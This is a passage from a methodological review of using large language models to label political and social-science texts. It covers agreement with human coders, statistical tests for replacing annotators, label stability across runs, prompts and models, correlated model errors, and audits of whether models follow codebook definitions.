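*Data Annotation with Large Language Models: Lessons from a Large Empirical Evaluation* (Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu, 2025) also studied 14 published political science articles, with 15 models, but reached a less favorable conclusion. Yang (2025) wrote on Bluesky that the models' agreement with the original labels was "pretty low" and their agreement with one another only moderate. According to a reader's notes on the paper, *Yang, Wang, Zhou & Xu (2025) — LLM Annotation Evaluation*, alpha was 0.12 to 0.41 between the models and the original labels and 0.16 to 0.69 between models. Replacing the original labels with the models' labels often changed the articles' conclusions.

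The two studies used different reference labels. Yang and colleagues compared the models with labels that the original researchers had produced, some by hand and some with supervised models, which learn to classify texts from labeled examples. When a language model disagrees with a supervised model, the language model may be right. The people who labeled texts by hand may have had training and team discussions that the published article doesn't describe, while the language model had only a prompt. Nakamura, Tan and Yean replaced all these labels with their own and gave people and models the same instructions.

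The two teams also judged alpha by different standards, which explains much of the contrast between the studies. The notes on Yang and colleagues' paper compare the models' alpha of 0.12 to 0.41 with the much higher recommended threshold of 0.80. Nakamura, Tan and Yean compared their models' alpha with that of human coders on the same texts. On their less reliable tasks, the models' alpha was 0.29 to 0.44, which is also far below 0.80 but matches or exceeds the human coders' 0.28.

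Model size explains less. Yang and colleagues tested models with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and found that those with at least 12 billion were more reliable. But two smaller models in Nakamura, Tan and Yean's study, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, stayed within the ranges in the table above.

Yang and colleagues' results show that a researcher can't expect a language model to reproduce a published dataset. Nakamura, Tan and Yean's results suggest that a new group of people working from the article alone would often fail too. Neither study shows how a model compares with a trained team. Yang and colleagues came closer to testing this when they coded 20 texts together, settled their differences, and then labeled some texts themselves as a check. Nakamura and colleagues rejected such preparation because it gives people information that the models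 lack. But research teams normally prepare this way, and they could write what they learn into the model's prompt.

### Separating ambiguity from error

A researcher could also remove ambiguous texts before testing the models. Haman did this in ContentBench, a public benchmark of 1,000 social media posts about academic research. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts. These two models and Claude Opus 4.1 then assigned each post to one of five categories, such as genuine praise or sarcastic critique, and Haman kept a post only if all three chose the same category. Haman also read every post and label to check for obvious mistakes.

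The best of the 59 low-cost models tested matched 97% to 99% of these labels, and labeling 50,000 posts with them would cost between one and about five dollars. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind early ChatGPT, matched 80% of the labels on the half of the posts that Haman spread evenly across the five categories. The other half contained only sarcastic critiques that GPT-3.5 Turbo had misread. Most of the best models recognized nearly all of these critiques, but Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, recognized 4%.

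These results show that conclusions drawn from GPT-3.5 can be badly out of date. They provide little evidence about whether models can replace human coders, because no team of human coders labeled the posts. Seven of the ten best models came from Google and OpenAI, whose models had written the posts and helped to label them, so some of the agreement may reflect tendencies that models from the same developer share. The unanimity rule also removed borderline cases, which caused most of the disagreement in Nakamura, Tan and Yean's study. Haman therefore describes the scores as performance on clearly classifiable posts, not as evidence of parity with trained coders.

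Xu and colleagues kept the ambiguous texts and estimated how much of a model's error those texts caused. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 on four tasks from education research, such as rating how far a teacher's reply builds on what a student said. GPT-5 was more accurate on all four. By their estimate, nearly all of the improvement came from a drop in errors specific to the model, while errors due to the task changed by less than one percentage point. They take this as evidence that better models don't remove task ambiguity.

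Their formula, which compares people's error rate with the model's, makes that result likely in advance. Suppose people are one step off on 10% of texts and a better model reduces its rate from 30% to 20%. The part of the model's error rate that the formula attributes to the task falls from 7.5% to 6.7%, and the part it attributes to the model falls from 22.5% to 13.3%, regardless of which texts the model now gets right.

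### The alternative annotator test

A researcher who has compared a model with people still has to decide whether the match is close enough. For this decision, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test of whether the model agrees with a group of annotators about as well as a member of the group does. The test requires at least three annotators and, by their estimate, usually 50 to 100 texts.

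The researcher sets aside one annotator and scores that person on each text by the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label, then scores the model the same way. The person and the model each get an advantage probability, which is the share of texts on which their score is at least as high as the other's. Ties count for both, so the two probabilities can add up to more than 1.

The null hypothesis is that the model is worse than the person by at least a margin, ε:

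H0: advantage probability (model) ≤ advantage probability (person) − ε

The researcher tries to reject this hypothesis with a one-sided t-test on the text-by-text differences between the person and the model. The margin allows for the higher cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.

Suppose that on 100 texts the model and the person tie on 80, the model scores higher on 8 and the person scores higher on 12. The model's advantage probability is 0.88 and the person's is 0.92. With the margin of 0.2 for experts, the test statistic is −3.6 and the model passes. With the margin of 0.1 for crowd workers, it is −1.3 and the model fails. The same labels would therefore justify replacing an expert but not a crowd worker. The larger margin for experts makes sense as a comparison of costs, since experts charge more,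 but it allows more error where accuracy probably matters most. A researcher who cares more about accuracy than cost should choose the margin based on how much error the study can tolerate.

The researcher repeats the test for each annotator, corrects for multiple testing, and counts the rejected null hypotheses. The share rejected is the model's winning rate. A model passes if its winning rate is at least 0.5, so with three annotators it has to win against at least two.

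Calderon and colleagues applied the test to ten datasets with six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On nine datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Adding four labeled examples to the prompt often helped, while asking the model to reason step by step often made results worse. On images of skin lesions, every model they tested passed on color features but struggled with shape features.

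A model can pass the test without high accuracy. In one dataset, eight crowd workers chose among 16 possible relationships between two words, and any two of them agreed only 33% of the time. GPT-4o matched the majority's answer on 38% of the items and passed. In another dataset, three experts compared pairs of chatbot conversations. GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% of those items but won against none of the experts. Disagreement among annotators generally makes the test harder to pass because their labels are a less stable standard, and the second dataset's small size (120 items) also made passing harder. Even so, as in the crowd workers' dataset, a model whose labels are poor measurements can pass if the people's labels are poor too.

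### An equivalence test built on alpha

In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) test whether a model can replace any one person in a group of annotators without changing how much the group agrees. They calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the group, then recalculate it with one person's labels replaced by the model's, and repeat this for each person. If alpha hardly changes, they consider the model indistinguishable from a person.

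An ordinary significance test can't establish this, because failing to find a difference may only mean the sample was too small. He and colleagues use two one-sided tests, a standard method for showing that two quantities are nearly equal. The tests have to reject both the hypothesis that alpha falls by more than a margin when the model joins the group and the hypothesis that it rises by more than that margin. The larger p-value is the result. To set the margin, they measure the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people and multiply it by a fraction, such as 0.5.

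One study tested GPT-4o mini on 100 films that people had rated from 1 to 5, and on politicians' statements about COVID-19 that crowd workers had rated for truthfulness on three levels. The film groups had 19 people and the fact-checking groups had 43. For the films, the model was given a list of titles and told to respond as an average movie watcher, so this task tests knowledge of popular taste more than the ability to apply a codebook to a text.

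| | Film ratings | Fact-checking |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among people | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha with one person replaced by the model | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha with one person replaced by random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| p-value for the model | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| p-value for random labels | 0.505 | 0.092 |

The model passed the test on films but not on fact-checking. He et al. attribute the difference to the knowledge that fact-checking requires, and found that the model avoided "true" and "false" and chose the middle category too often. Average alpha on fact-checking was slightly higher with the model than without it, so the failure doesn't show that the model agreed poorly with the human coders. Random labels also failed, but they came closer to passing than the model did.

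The reason is probably the design of the test. The crowd workers agreed only slightly more than chance, so almost any labels would have fitted in with theirs. Replacing one person among 43 also has little effect on alpha, because, as He and colleagues show, the effect of a replacement shrinks in proportion to the size of the group. The margin depends on how much two groups of people happen to differ in alpha. In the fact-checking data it had a standard deviation of 0.030 across ten runs, nearly as large as the margin itself. If two groups have almost the same alpha by chance, the margin is close to zero and even a very good model will fail.

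The p-values also depend on how many samples He and colleagues chose to draw. To estimate uncertainty, they drew hundreds of samples of 40 items and treated the alpha from each as an observation. Drawing more samples adds observations without adding texts or people, so it can lower the p-value. On the film data, the p-values did tend to fall as the number of samples rose. The p-value of 0.004 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

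### When people and models share an error

Both tests measure how closely a model's labels resemble people's, so they support a claim of validity only if the people's labels are valid. Nakamura and colleagues argue that human coding has long counted as evidence that a measure captures its construct, and that some of this evidence therefore applies to a model that agrees with people as well as they agree with one another. The argument is strongest where people agree closely, as on negative campaigning. It does not support using a model to label emotive rhetoric, where the three PhD students agreed no better than chance.

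Close agreement among people can also hide a common error. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model that always gives the annotators' majority label gets the highest possible advantage probability, 1. Suppose 15 of 100 news reports describe football crowds and the codebook has no rule about them. Three coders label all 15 as protests and agree on everything else. A model that copies them ties with each coder on every text, so it passes even though it overcounts protests. A second model matches the coders on the other 85 texts but correctly labels the football crowds as not protests. Its advantage probability is 0.85, against 1 for each coder. Even with the margin of 0.2 for experts, the difference is too uncertain to reject the null hypothesis, so the second model fails against all three coders.

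Nakamura, Tan and Yean's study may offer a small example of this. On the texts that were easy for the models, the models matched the PhD students 96% of the time but the specialists only 90%. The students and models may have shared a lay reading that the specialists rejected. However, the comparison covers only 20 texts, so the gap amounts to little more than one text and could easily be chance.

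A model can also resemble a human coder and still distort an estimate more. Suppose three people divide 9,000 articles equally. One overstates the share of protests by ten percentage points, another understates it by ten and the third gets it right, so the errors cancel and the overall share is correct. A model that makes the same errors as the first person would fit into this group equally well, but if it labels all 9,000 articles, the overall share is ten points too high. Like agreement coefficients, neither test measures the direction of a model's errors, and a researcher who compares regions or periods would have to run either test separately for each one.

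Replacing the annotators' majority with a better reference helps. Calderon and colleagues describe a variant of their test that uses a single expert as the standard, so a model gets no credit for sharing the other annotators' mistakes, although it still gets credit for sharing the expert's. Where a record exists, as with politicians' parties, researchers can check labels against it instead of relying on anyone's judgment. Nakamura and colleagues advise researchers to start with a random sample and then concentrate human review on texts on which the models disagree. Reviewing disagreements is an efficient way to find gaps in a codebook, but it misses errors that every model makes, so specialists also need to review texts on which all the models agree.

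## How stable model labels are across runs, prompts and models

Researchers usually compare a single set of model labels with those of human coders. Rerunning the model, rewording the prompt or switching to another model can change the labels for the same texts.

Changing the run, the prompt or the model resembles a familiar check on human coders. Rerunning the same prompt is like asking a coder to label the same texts again a few months later. Rewording the prompt is like rewriting the coder's instructions, and switching models is like using a second coder.

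Comparing labels across runs, prompts and models only partly resembles checking the reliability of human coders. A person who recodes texts may have forgotten the first labels, so a match suggests that the rule is clear. A model's parameters don't change between runs, so a match may only mean that it repeated the same calculation. A trained coder knows what the researcher is after and can look past awkward phrasing, but a model has only the words in the prompt. Two people hired separately bring different experience to the work, while models from different companies learn from much of the same text.

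### Running the same model again

Models usually pick each word partly at random, and even at temperature zero, small rounding differences between computer chips can change the label of a borderline text.

Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, measured how much labels vary between runs on twelve labeling tasks. They ran GPT-3.5 30 times with the same prompt on up to 500 texts per task, treated each run as a coder and calculated Krippendorff's alpha across the runs. On most tasks alpha quickly settled at a high value. It was lowest when the model predicted how Americans had voted from short profiles that left out party and ideology, which gave it little relevant information.

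More recent models also give similar overall scores from run to run. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, report modest but nearly identical F1 scores of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144 for three runs of Gemma 4 on political advertising. But two runs with the same F1 can mislabel different texts, so researchers should also count how many labels change between runs.

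A model's label can also stay the same across runs while the probability behind it varies. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, asked GPT-4o 100 times which of two business models was better. The probability it assigned to the first ranged from 0.68 to 0.92, and the range persisted at temperature zero. The more probable answer was the same every time, but a range that wide around 0.5 would have changed the label in some runs. The test used only one pair of descriptions, so we can't tell from it how often real texts fall that close to 0.5.

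### Rewording the prompt

Rewording a prompt usually changes labels more than rerunning it does. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote ten formal and ten conversational prompts for each of two tasks, all with the same meaning and requested output format. Liu ran them at temperature zero on GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1-8B.

One task was to identify the kind of answer a question calls for, such as a number, a place or a person. Across 500 questions, GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 0.55 to 0.81 depending on the prompt, and Llama's ranged from 0.39 to 0.76. GPT-4o mini did best when told to "examine the meaning of the question" and worst when asked what kind of answer someone asking the question would expect. Liu wrote all the prompts alone, so prompts from several researchers might vary more.

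The other task was to rate 1,200 statements on the six-step truthfulness scale of PolitiFact, a fact-checking site. Liu scored each label by its closeness to PolitiFact's verdict, from 0 for the opposite end of the scale to 1 for an exact match. Average closeness varied little between prompts, from 0.755 to 0.770 for GPT-4o mini and from 0.692 to 0.721 for Llama. Only about 30% of labels matched exactly, so Liu describes the models as consistent but wrong.

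The labels were less consistent than these averages suggest. Depending on the pair, two prompts gave the same label to only 46% to 71% of the statements. Weak labels can also get a fairly high closeness score. The sample had 200 statements from each step, so if the steps are equally spaced, a program that always chose the third step would score 0.70, about the same as Llama.

Barrie and colleagues automated a test of how stable labels are when the prompt is reworded. A separate program paraphrases the researcher's prompt ten times, the model labels the same texts with each version, and alpha across the versions is the prompt stability score. They repeated this at 25 settings that moved the paraphrases progressively further from the original. Agreement at the extreme settings means little, because some of the prompts no longer made sense. But on several tasks, including the tone of news articles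 and the stance of political tweets, alpha fell below 0.8 or varied widely while the paraphrases were still close to the original.

Low agreement had different causes in different datasets. When GPT-3.5 sorted British survey answers by the issue they named, it often returned something other than the required number. Agreement rose sharply once the researchers removed these malformed outputs, although the remaining texts may have been easier to label. Removing malformed outputs hardly helped with the short voter profiles. The full set of GPT-3.5 tests cost about $158, and for most datasets 2% of the texts were enough to show the main pattern.

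Törnberg suggested in 2024 that researchers could use a stability check instead of a validation procedure, as a shortcut for judging whether a model can do a task reliably. Barrie and colleagues, including Törnberg, now recommend it as a step before validation and note that a highly stable classifier can still be wrong. A stability check is therefore useful for rejecting prompts but doesn't replace validation.

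Camuffo and colleagues recommend planning for variation across runs, prompts and models. To assign each text a single label, they suggest running three to five paraphrases of the prompt 20 times each on two models, which produces 120 to 200 labels per text. Most researchers could afford this only on a sample. Part of their evidence is a test in which restructuring the clauses of a question moved the answer by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings, while swapping in synonyms moved it by about 3. This test, too, used the single pair of business descriptions.

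### Switching to another model

No model is best at every task. *Magic Words or Methodical Work?* (McLaren, Cross and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models on four political science tasks, and a different model came first on each. Size predicted performance poorly, and the 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did better than the 70-billion one. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc, 2024) compared seven models with expert labels on nine tasks from management research. For spotting breakdowns in customer service dialogs, agreement with the experts (kappa) ranged from 0.22 to 0.74 across models.

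Camuffo and colleagues report the lowest agreement between models, an average kappa of 0.026 among six models. This is not evidence that the models disagree about texts, because each model chose between the same two descriptions 20 times and the researchers paired the answers in order. If two copies of one model each picked the first description at random 80% of the time, they would match on 68% of draws and still have a kappa of about zero. Camuffo and colleagues acknowledge that kappa strictly requires distinct items. The raw choices are more informative. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the first description every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the second 85% of the time.

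### Errors that models share

Agreement among several models is comparable to agreement among people who reached the same answer separately only if the models make their mistakes independently.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera tested this by comparing which texts each model got wrong, using human labels as the reference. For each pair of models they calculated the Jaccard overlap:

overlap = texts both models mislabeled / texts at least one of them mislabeled

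Suppose two models each mislabel 230 of 1,000 texts. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 53 texts and at least one would be wrong on about 407, an overlap of 53/407, or 0.13. An overlap of 0.52 would mean they shared about 157 errors.

The study compared generative models such as GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4 with RoBERTa, an older kind of language model that researchers train on labeled examples of the task. It used two datasets, one of tweets by members of Congress labeled civil or uncivil, and one of articles labeled by whether they conveyed a political threat.

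| Average error overlap | Tweets | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Between generative models | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Between generative models and RoBERTa | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Expected if errors were independent | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The tweet comparison used five setups built on four generative models, with Mistral run on two different prompts. Even the least similar pair had an overlap of 0.44. All five setups mislabeled the same 298 tweets, or 10.3% of the total. If each setup had independently mislabeled 23% of the tweets, all five would have been wrong on about two tweets.

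Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the human labels. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera cite an audit of ten widely used test datasets that found errors in an average of at least 3.3% of labels. Others may come from ambiguous tweets. RoBERTa matched the human label on 182 of the 298 tweets, but it was trained on labels by the same coders, so it may have learned their habits as well as the construct. The independence figures also don't describe real human coders, who make the same mistakes when they share training or a faulty codebook.

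Other researchers have found the same pattern outside social science. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so using more accurate models may not solve the problem. In one benchmark, two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

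### What majority voting can fix

A majority vote corrects errors that models make on different texts. Five independent models that were each right 77% of the time would produce a correct majority on about 92% of texts. On the congressional tweets, a vote among the five generative setups could match the human labels on at most 89.7%, because all five were wrong on the rest. RoBERTa labeled 182 of those remaining tweets correctly, but adding its vote would not help because the other five would outvote it.

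The value of a panel can be expressed as a number of independent votes. If n models have errors with an average correlation of ρ, then

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. About half of the mistakes on these items came from overusing the label "contradiction", which was correct for only 16.5% of all items. Voting would therefore have preserved a bias toward that label.

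*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data, found that 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes because their errors were correlated. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, and averaged 0.36. At that average, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to fewer than 2.8 independent votes. Combining all 21 still did better than using any one alone, but adding a model from a new family helps more than adding another prompt for the same model.

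Voting across prompts mainly improves consistency. In Liu's question task, agreement between GPT-4o mini's labels rose from 0.71 with single prompts to 0.95 with votes across ten prompts, and average accuracy rose by about 9%. But if Liu drew the groups at random from the same 20 prompts, two groups of ten would share five prompts on average, which by itself would raise their agreement. Liu also warns that voting can reinforce a bias that the model has under every prompt.

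A majority vote among models can make labels worse. Cheng and colleagues took the best model for each task and put the texts it was least confident about to a majority vote with the second- and third-best models. This improved the labels for dialog breakdowns, but when the task was to identify a speaker's intent, agreement with the experts fell as more texts went to a vote. The best model had a kappa of 0.43 and the other two had 0.34 and 0.25, so the weaker models could outvote it when it was right.

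Timoneda and Vallejo Vera therefore advise researchers to include different kinds of models, fix the voting rule in advance, and compare the models' vote with the best single model on expert-labeled texts. Researchers can also weight the votes by accuracy, although a model with a lower overall score may be the best for a particular category.

### Using disagreement to find hard texts

Even when a vote among models is not useful, their disagreement can show a researcher which texts to check. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports that models disagree more often on texts that divide people. *When Models Disagree* (2026) sorts public comments on policy by whether the models agree, differ on the theme or differ on the commenter's stance, then directs human coders to the comments on which the models remain divided.

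Researchers have to run the models to find the texts on which they disagree. In *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), three models decided whether administrative texts described research. Features such as generic wording predicted disagreement only modestly better than chance, with a score of 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The human reference label differed from the models' majority on 41% of texts, after weighting for the sampling design. Many of these were vague descriptions of fellowships or general support, which the models labeled "unclear" and the human reference labeled "not research".

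A review of disagreements misses errors that every model makes. In the congressional data, RoBERTa and the five generative setups all gave the wrong label to 116 tweets. They were all correct on about 1,560, so about 7% of their unanimous labels were wrong. Shared errors can be much more common within a single category. All five generative models mislabeled the same 40% of the articles that the human coders had marked as conveying a threat. Researchers who also review a random sample of unanimous texts should make it large enough to include the rare category.

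### When a model is no longer available

A company can withdraw a model after a researcher has validated it. The published labels remain usable, but researchers can no longer apply the model to new texts or test it with another prompt. When a human coder leaves, the team can train a replacement with the same codebook, but Cheng and colleagues point out that no successor is guaranteed to behave like a withdrawn model. They note that OpenAI retired GPT-4o from its user interface in 2025, restored it and retired it again in 2026. A model can also change while its name stays the same, because some names ending in "latest" refer to a version that the company updates without notice.

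Cheng and colleagues propose finding a backup model before the original becomes unavailable. The researcher uses the original and several open-weight models to label the same expert-coded texts, then fits a logistic regression to estimate how the chance of a correct label differs between models. An open-weight model qualifies as a backup if the 95% confidence interval for its difference from the original includes zero. At least one model qualified in each of the five tasks they tested.

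This is a weak standard, because failing to detect a difference doesn't show that two models are equivalent. Suppose the original model is right on 160 of 200 texts and the backup on 148. Only the original is right on 26 texts, and only the backup is right on 14. The backup is six percentage points less accurate, but it qualifies because the confidence interval for the difference just includes zero. In the dialog intent task, the best closed model had a kappa of 0.43 and the best open-weight model 0.25, yet at least one open-weight model passed. This may be partly because the regression counts exact matches instead of using kappa. An equivalence test with a margin chosen in advance would give better evidence.

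Two models with equal accuracy can produce different totals. Researchers should therefore also compare the direction of the models' errors, and recalculate their downstream estimate with the backup model's labels.

Using an open-weight model from the start avoids the problem of a provider withdrawing the model, because the researcher can save the exact file and share it with the prompt, settings and software. McLaren and colleagues chose open-weight models partly for this reason. Reruns may still differ slightly, so Timoneda and Vallejo Vera suggest judging a replication by whether its results fall within a range set in advance, such as two standard deviations of the original average. A saved model also repeats its systematic errors, so its original labels need validation as much as a closed model's do.

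## Testing whether a model follows its codebook

Even with a saved model and a fixed prompt, comparing a model's labels with an expert's doesn't show which rule the model applied. Words such as "protest" and "riot" are common in training data, so a model can give the expected label by relying on the everyday meaning of the label's name, without using the codebook's definition. When the everyday meaning matches the definition, both approaches produce the same labels.

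The two meanings differ for gatherings in support of a person or policy, which many people would call protests but which CAMEO excludes from its protest category. Suppose an archive has 500 reports of gatherings, and 100 of them describe gatherings of this kind. The other 400 describe protests under CAMEO. A model that labels all 500 as protests has a precision of 0.80, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89. Many researchers would accept that score, but the model overstates the number of protests by 25%, and by more in months when supportive gatherings make up a larger share of the reports.

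The codebook for political violence in Pakistan defines "assassination" unusually broadly. It covers any attempt by a non-state attacker to kill a specific person, even a failed one, and the label also applies when a body turns up with bullet wounds. When Halterman and Keith tested Mistral-7B on this codebook, the model was right 90% of the time when it used the label but missed 48% of the 1,433 assassinations. Reserving the word for prominent victims would lead to this kind of error, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether that was the cause.

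### How the tests work

An audit changes the codebook in a way that has a known effect on the correct answer, then checks whether the model's labels change accordingly. Suppose a codebook has entries for PROTEST, STRIKE and RALLY. A coder who follows it would label a news report about a march against fuel prices PROTEST.

If the researcher reverses or shuffles the entries, this coder still answers PROTEST, because the definitions have not changed. A model whose label changes is reacting to the order of the entries in the prompt.

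The researcher can also replace the category names with neutral placeholders such as LABEL_1 and LABEL_2. To code a text as a protest, the model must then answer with the placeholder beside the protest definition. A model that relied on the names will do worse.

In the hardest test, the researcher swaps the label names, so that STRIKE is now paired with the protest definition. For a text about a protest, a coder who follows the definitions answers STRIKE, while a model that relies on names answers PROTEST. This shows whether the model puts the definitions ahead of familiar names that contradict them, while the placeholder test shows only whether it can use the definitions when it has nothing else.

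Halterman and Keith added a test of exclusion rules. They wrote into a category's codebook entry that the category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and they inserted the sentence "And we also support elephants" into a document. The model should reject the category only when both the rule and the sentence are present. It passes if it answers correctly in all four combinations of original or altered codebook and original or altered document, so it can't pass by reacting to the word "elephant" alone.

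They also ran three simpler checks, which tested whether the model returns only labels from the codebook, whether it can name the category from a definition copied word for word, and whether it can name the category from one of the codebook's own examples. A person could pass these by looking up the text in the codebook.

### Results on three political codebooks

*Codebook LLMs* (*Political Analysis*, 2026) uses three datasets: protests in the United States, political violence in Pakistan, and sentences from party manifestos. The manifesto codebook has as many as 142 policy categories. Halterman and Keith chose four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and ran the audit tests on the codebook for the Pakistan dataset.

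Three of the four models did well on the simple checks. The fourth, OLMo-7B, did so badly that it was dropped. All four models' labels changed with the order of the codebook entries. Only Mistral-7B and Llama-8B went on to the harder tests. Both did poorly on the elephant test, and both did worse with placeholders or swapped names than with the original names.

Removing parts of the codebook gave similar results. Mistral-7B did best with the full codebook, but without the clarifications and examples, it did better with label names alone than with names and definitions. Halterman and Keith also read a sample of the model's answers. The model labeled one manifesto sentence in favor of education spending "welfare", although the codebook's welfare entry excludes education. It labeled one American event a rally, apparently because the first sentence contained the word "rally", although the event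 fit the definition of a demonstration.

Given only the codebook, the models had modest weighted F1 scores, which average the categories' F1 scores in proportion to their size. Mistral-7B scored 0.53 on the Pakistani reports, 0.65 on the American protests and 0.15 on the manifestos. The 0.65 is less impressive given that always answering with the most common category would score 0.51.

Halterman and Keith then fine-tuned the models by continuing their training on thousands of human-labeled examples. Mistral-7B's score rose from 0.53 to 0.82 on the Pakistani reports, from 0.65 to 0.72 on the American protests and from 0.15 to 0.38 on the manifestos.

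### What fine-tuning teaches

The higher scores could mean that fine-tuned models follow the definitions more closely, or that they have learned which labels the original coders tended to give to which kinds of text. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) repeated the swap test on the same three datasets before and after fine-tuning, using 1,000 documents per dataset and ten rearrangements of names and definitions. The table gives the results for Mistral-7B.

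| | American protests | Violence in Pakistan | Party manifestos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label follows the swapped definition | 10.8% | 12.9% | 3.2% |
| Label stays with the original name | 55.8% | 20.9% | 30.3% |
| Some other valid label | 32.4% | 65.3% | 57.9% |
| No valid label | 1.1% | 0.9% | 8.6% |
| Change after fine-tuning, swapped definition | −3.9 points | −0.2 points | −0.1 points |
| Change after fine-tuning, original name | +10.8 points | +29.4 points | +7.8 points |

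The model rarely followed the definitions, even after fine-tuning, which strengthened the link between the texts and the original names. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern with one small exception. On the manifestos, its labels followed the swapped definitions 2 points more often after fine-tuning, but they also kept the original names 4.6 points more often.

One likely reason is that the codebook was identical in all of Halterman and Keith's training examples. With no variation in the codebook to learn from, a model can improve its predictions without using the definitions. Fine-tuning is still worthwhile for a researcher who wants more labels like those the original coders produced. But if the researcher then revises the codebook, the fine-tuned model will probably keep applying the old one.

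The Pakistani column also shows that the model wasn't simply labeling by name. Two thirds of the model's labels there matched neither the name nor the definition, so the contradiction between the two seems to have disrupted its labeling.

Examples in the prompt can override definitions too. For each text, Mishra and colleagues added the most similar human-labeled examples to the prompt, which raised Mistral-7B's score on the Pakistani reports from 0.55 to 0.77. A simple program that gave each text the most common label among those examples, without using a language model, achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement on the two datasets where examples helped substantially. Changing the labels on the examples changed the model's answers, and models followed swapped definitions far more often when the example labels matched those definitions. A researcher who revises a definition should therefore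 relabel the examples as well.

### Longer codebooks and the order of entries

*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a more detailed codebook makes models follow its rules more closely. It uses PLOVER, a scheme for coding what one political actor does to another, whose labels depend on rules that keywords can't capture. For example, when an activist announces a hunger strike against the security forces, the action is labeled THREATEN. Staging the strike is labeled PROTEST, and ending it after negotiations is labeled YIELD.

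Four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters chose among 15 labels for each of 1,033 examples. Their average macro-F1 was 0.457 with label names alone. Short definitions raised it to 0.574, and an enriched codebook with worked examples and rules for easily confused categories raised it to 0.633. The codebook helped much less in telling cooperation from conflict, raising the score from 0.893 to 0.914, presumably because the everyday meaning of the labels is enough for that distinction.

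Even with the enriched codebook, the labels depended on the order of the entries. On a subset of 312 examples, reversing the entries changed 21.2% of the labels, or about 66. Accuracy hardly changed, from 0.619 to 0.625, because nearly as many labels became wrong as became right. A researcher who checked only accuracy would have concluded that the two orders were interchangeable. With the shorter codebook, reversal changed 25.5% of the labels, so the added detail helped a little.

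The enriched codebook didn't help on the other tests. With placeholder names, weighted F1 was 0.566 for the short codebook and 0.519 for the enriched one. When the prompt contained labeled examples but no full definitions, the score was 0.152, so the models were using the definitions when they had them. With swapped names, the scores fell to 0.105 for the short codebook and 0.081 for the enriched one. For example, one setup answered THREATEN for a report that North Korea had threatened to shell a Christmas tree, even though its codebook attached the name AID to the definition of a threat.

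The swap scores probably understate how well models follow the codebook, as He and colleagues explain. They renamed the entries but left the original names elsewhere in the prompt. The instructions still classified a "protest to request" as PROTEST, and some definitions still referred to other categories by their old names. A model that answered PROTEST may therefore have been following the instructions. He and colleagues also used only one rearrangement, and Mishra and colleagues found that results varied considerably across the ten they tried.

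None of these studies gave people the same altered codebooks. A person would probably handle reversed entries well but might make mistakes with swapped names, so a perfect score may be too strict a standard for the swap test.

The models were also small. Newer ones do much better on the Pakistani codebook, as the comparison with human coders showed, but a model that knows the names would also agree closely with the original labels. Researchers who use a current frontier model need to run the tests on that model, because the results for Mistral-7B don't show how it will behave.

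### Auditing the codebook itself

Sometimes a model disagrees with the reference labels because the codebook is unclear. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, propose a procedure for finding out. The researcher runs the model on a labeled set of texts, picks the categories with the worst scores or the largest gap between precision and recall, and checks which categories the model confuses. The researcher then reads five to ten of the affected texts beside the codebook and assigns each error to one of four causes:

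- the rule is clear and the model broke it;
- the rule is clear and the reference label is wrong, or similar texts have inconsistent reference labels;
- the rule is incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory, but clearer wording would fix it;
- the case needs a new decision about what the concept means.

The researcher rewrites a codebook entry only if the third cause applies and the same problem recurs in most of the texts reviewed, and then tests the revision on a separate set of texts.

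The Pakistani codebook has a problem of this kind. Its definition requires a violent political demonstration to arise from a political event, yet one of its examples of the category is a mob that beat police over a raid on a gambling den. The raid is hardly a political event, so a careful coder could defend either answer.

Tai and Li applied the procedure to this codebook and to one on how politicians claim credit for decisions at European summits, using Llama-3.3-70B. In the Pakistani data, the weakest category was "other" (F1 of 0.40), which is hard to define because it holds whatever the other categories exclude. Tai and Li found incomplete or conflicting rules in both codebooks, and their revisions reduced the targeted errors on the held-out texts. Some but not all of the revisions also helped a second model.

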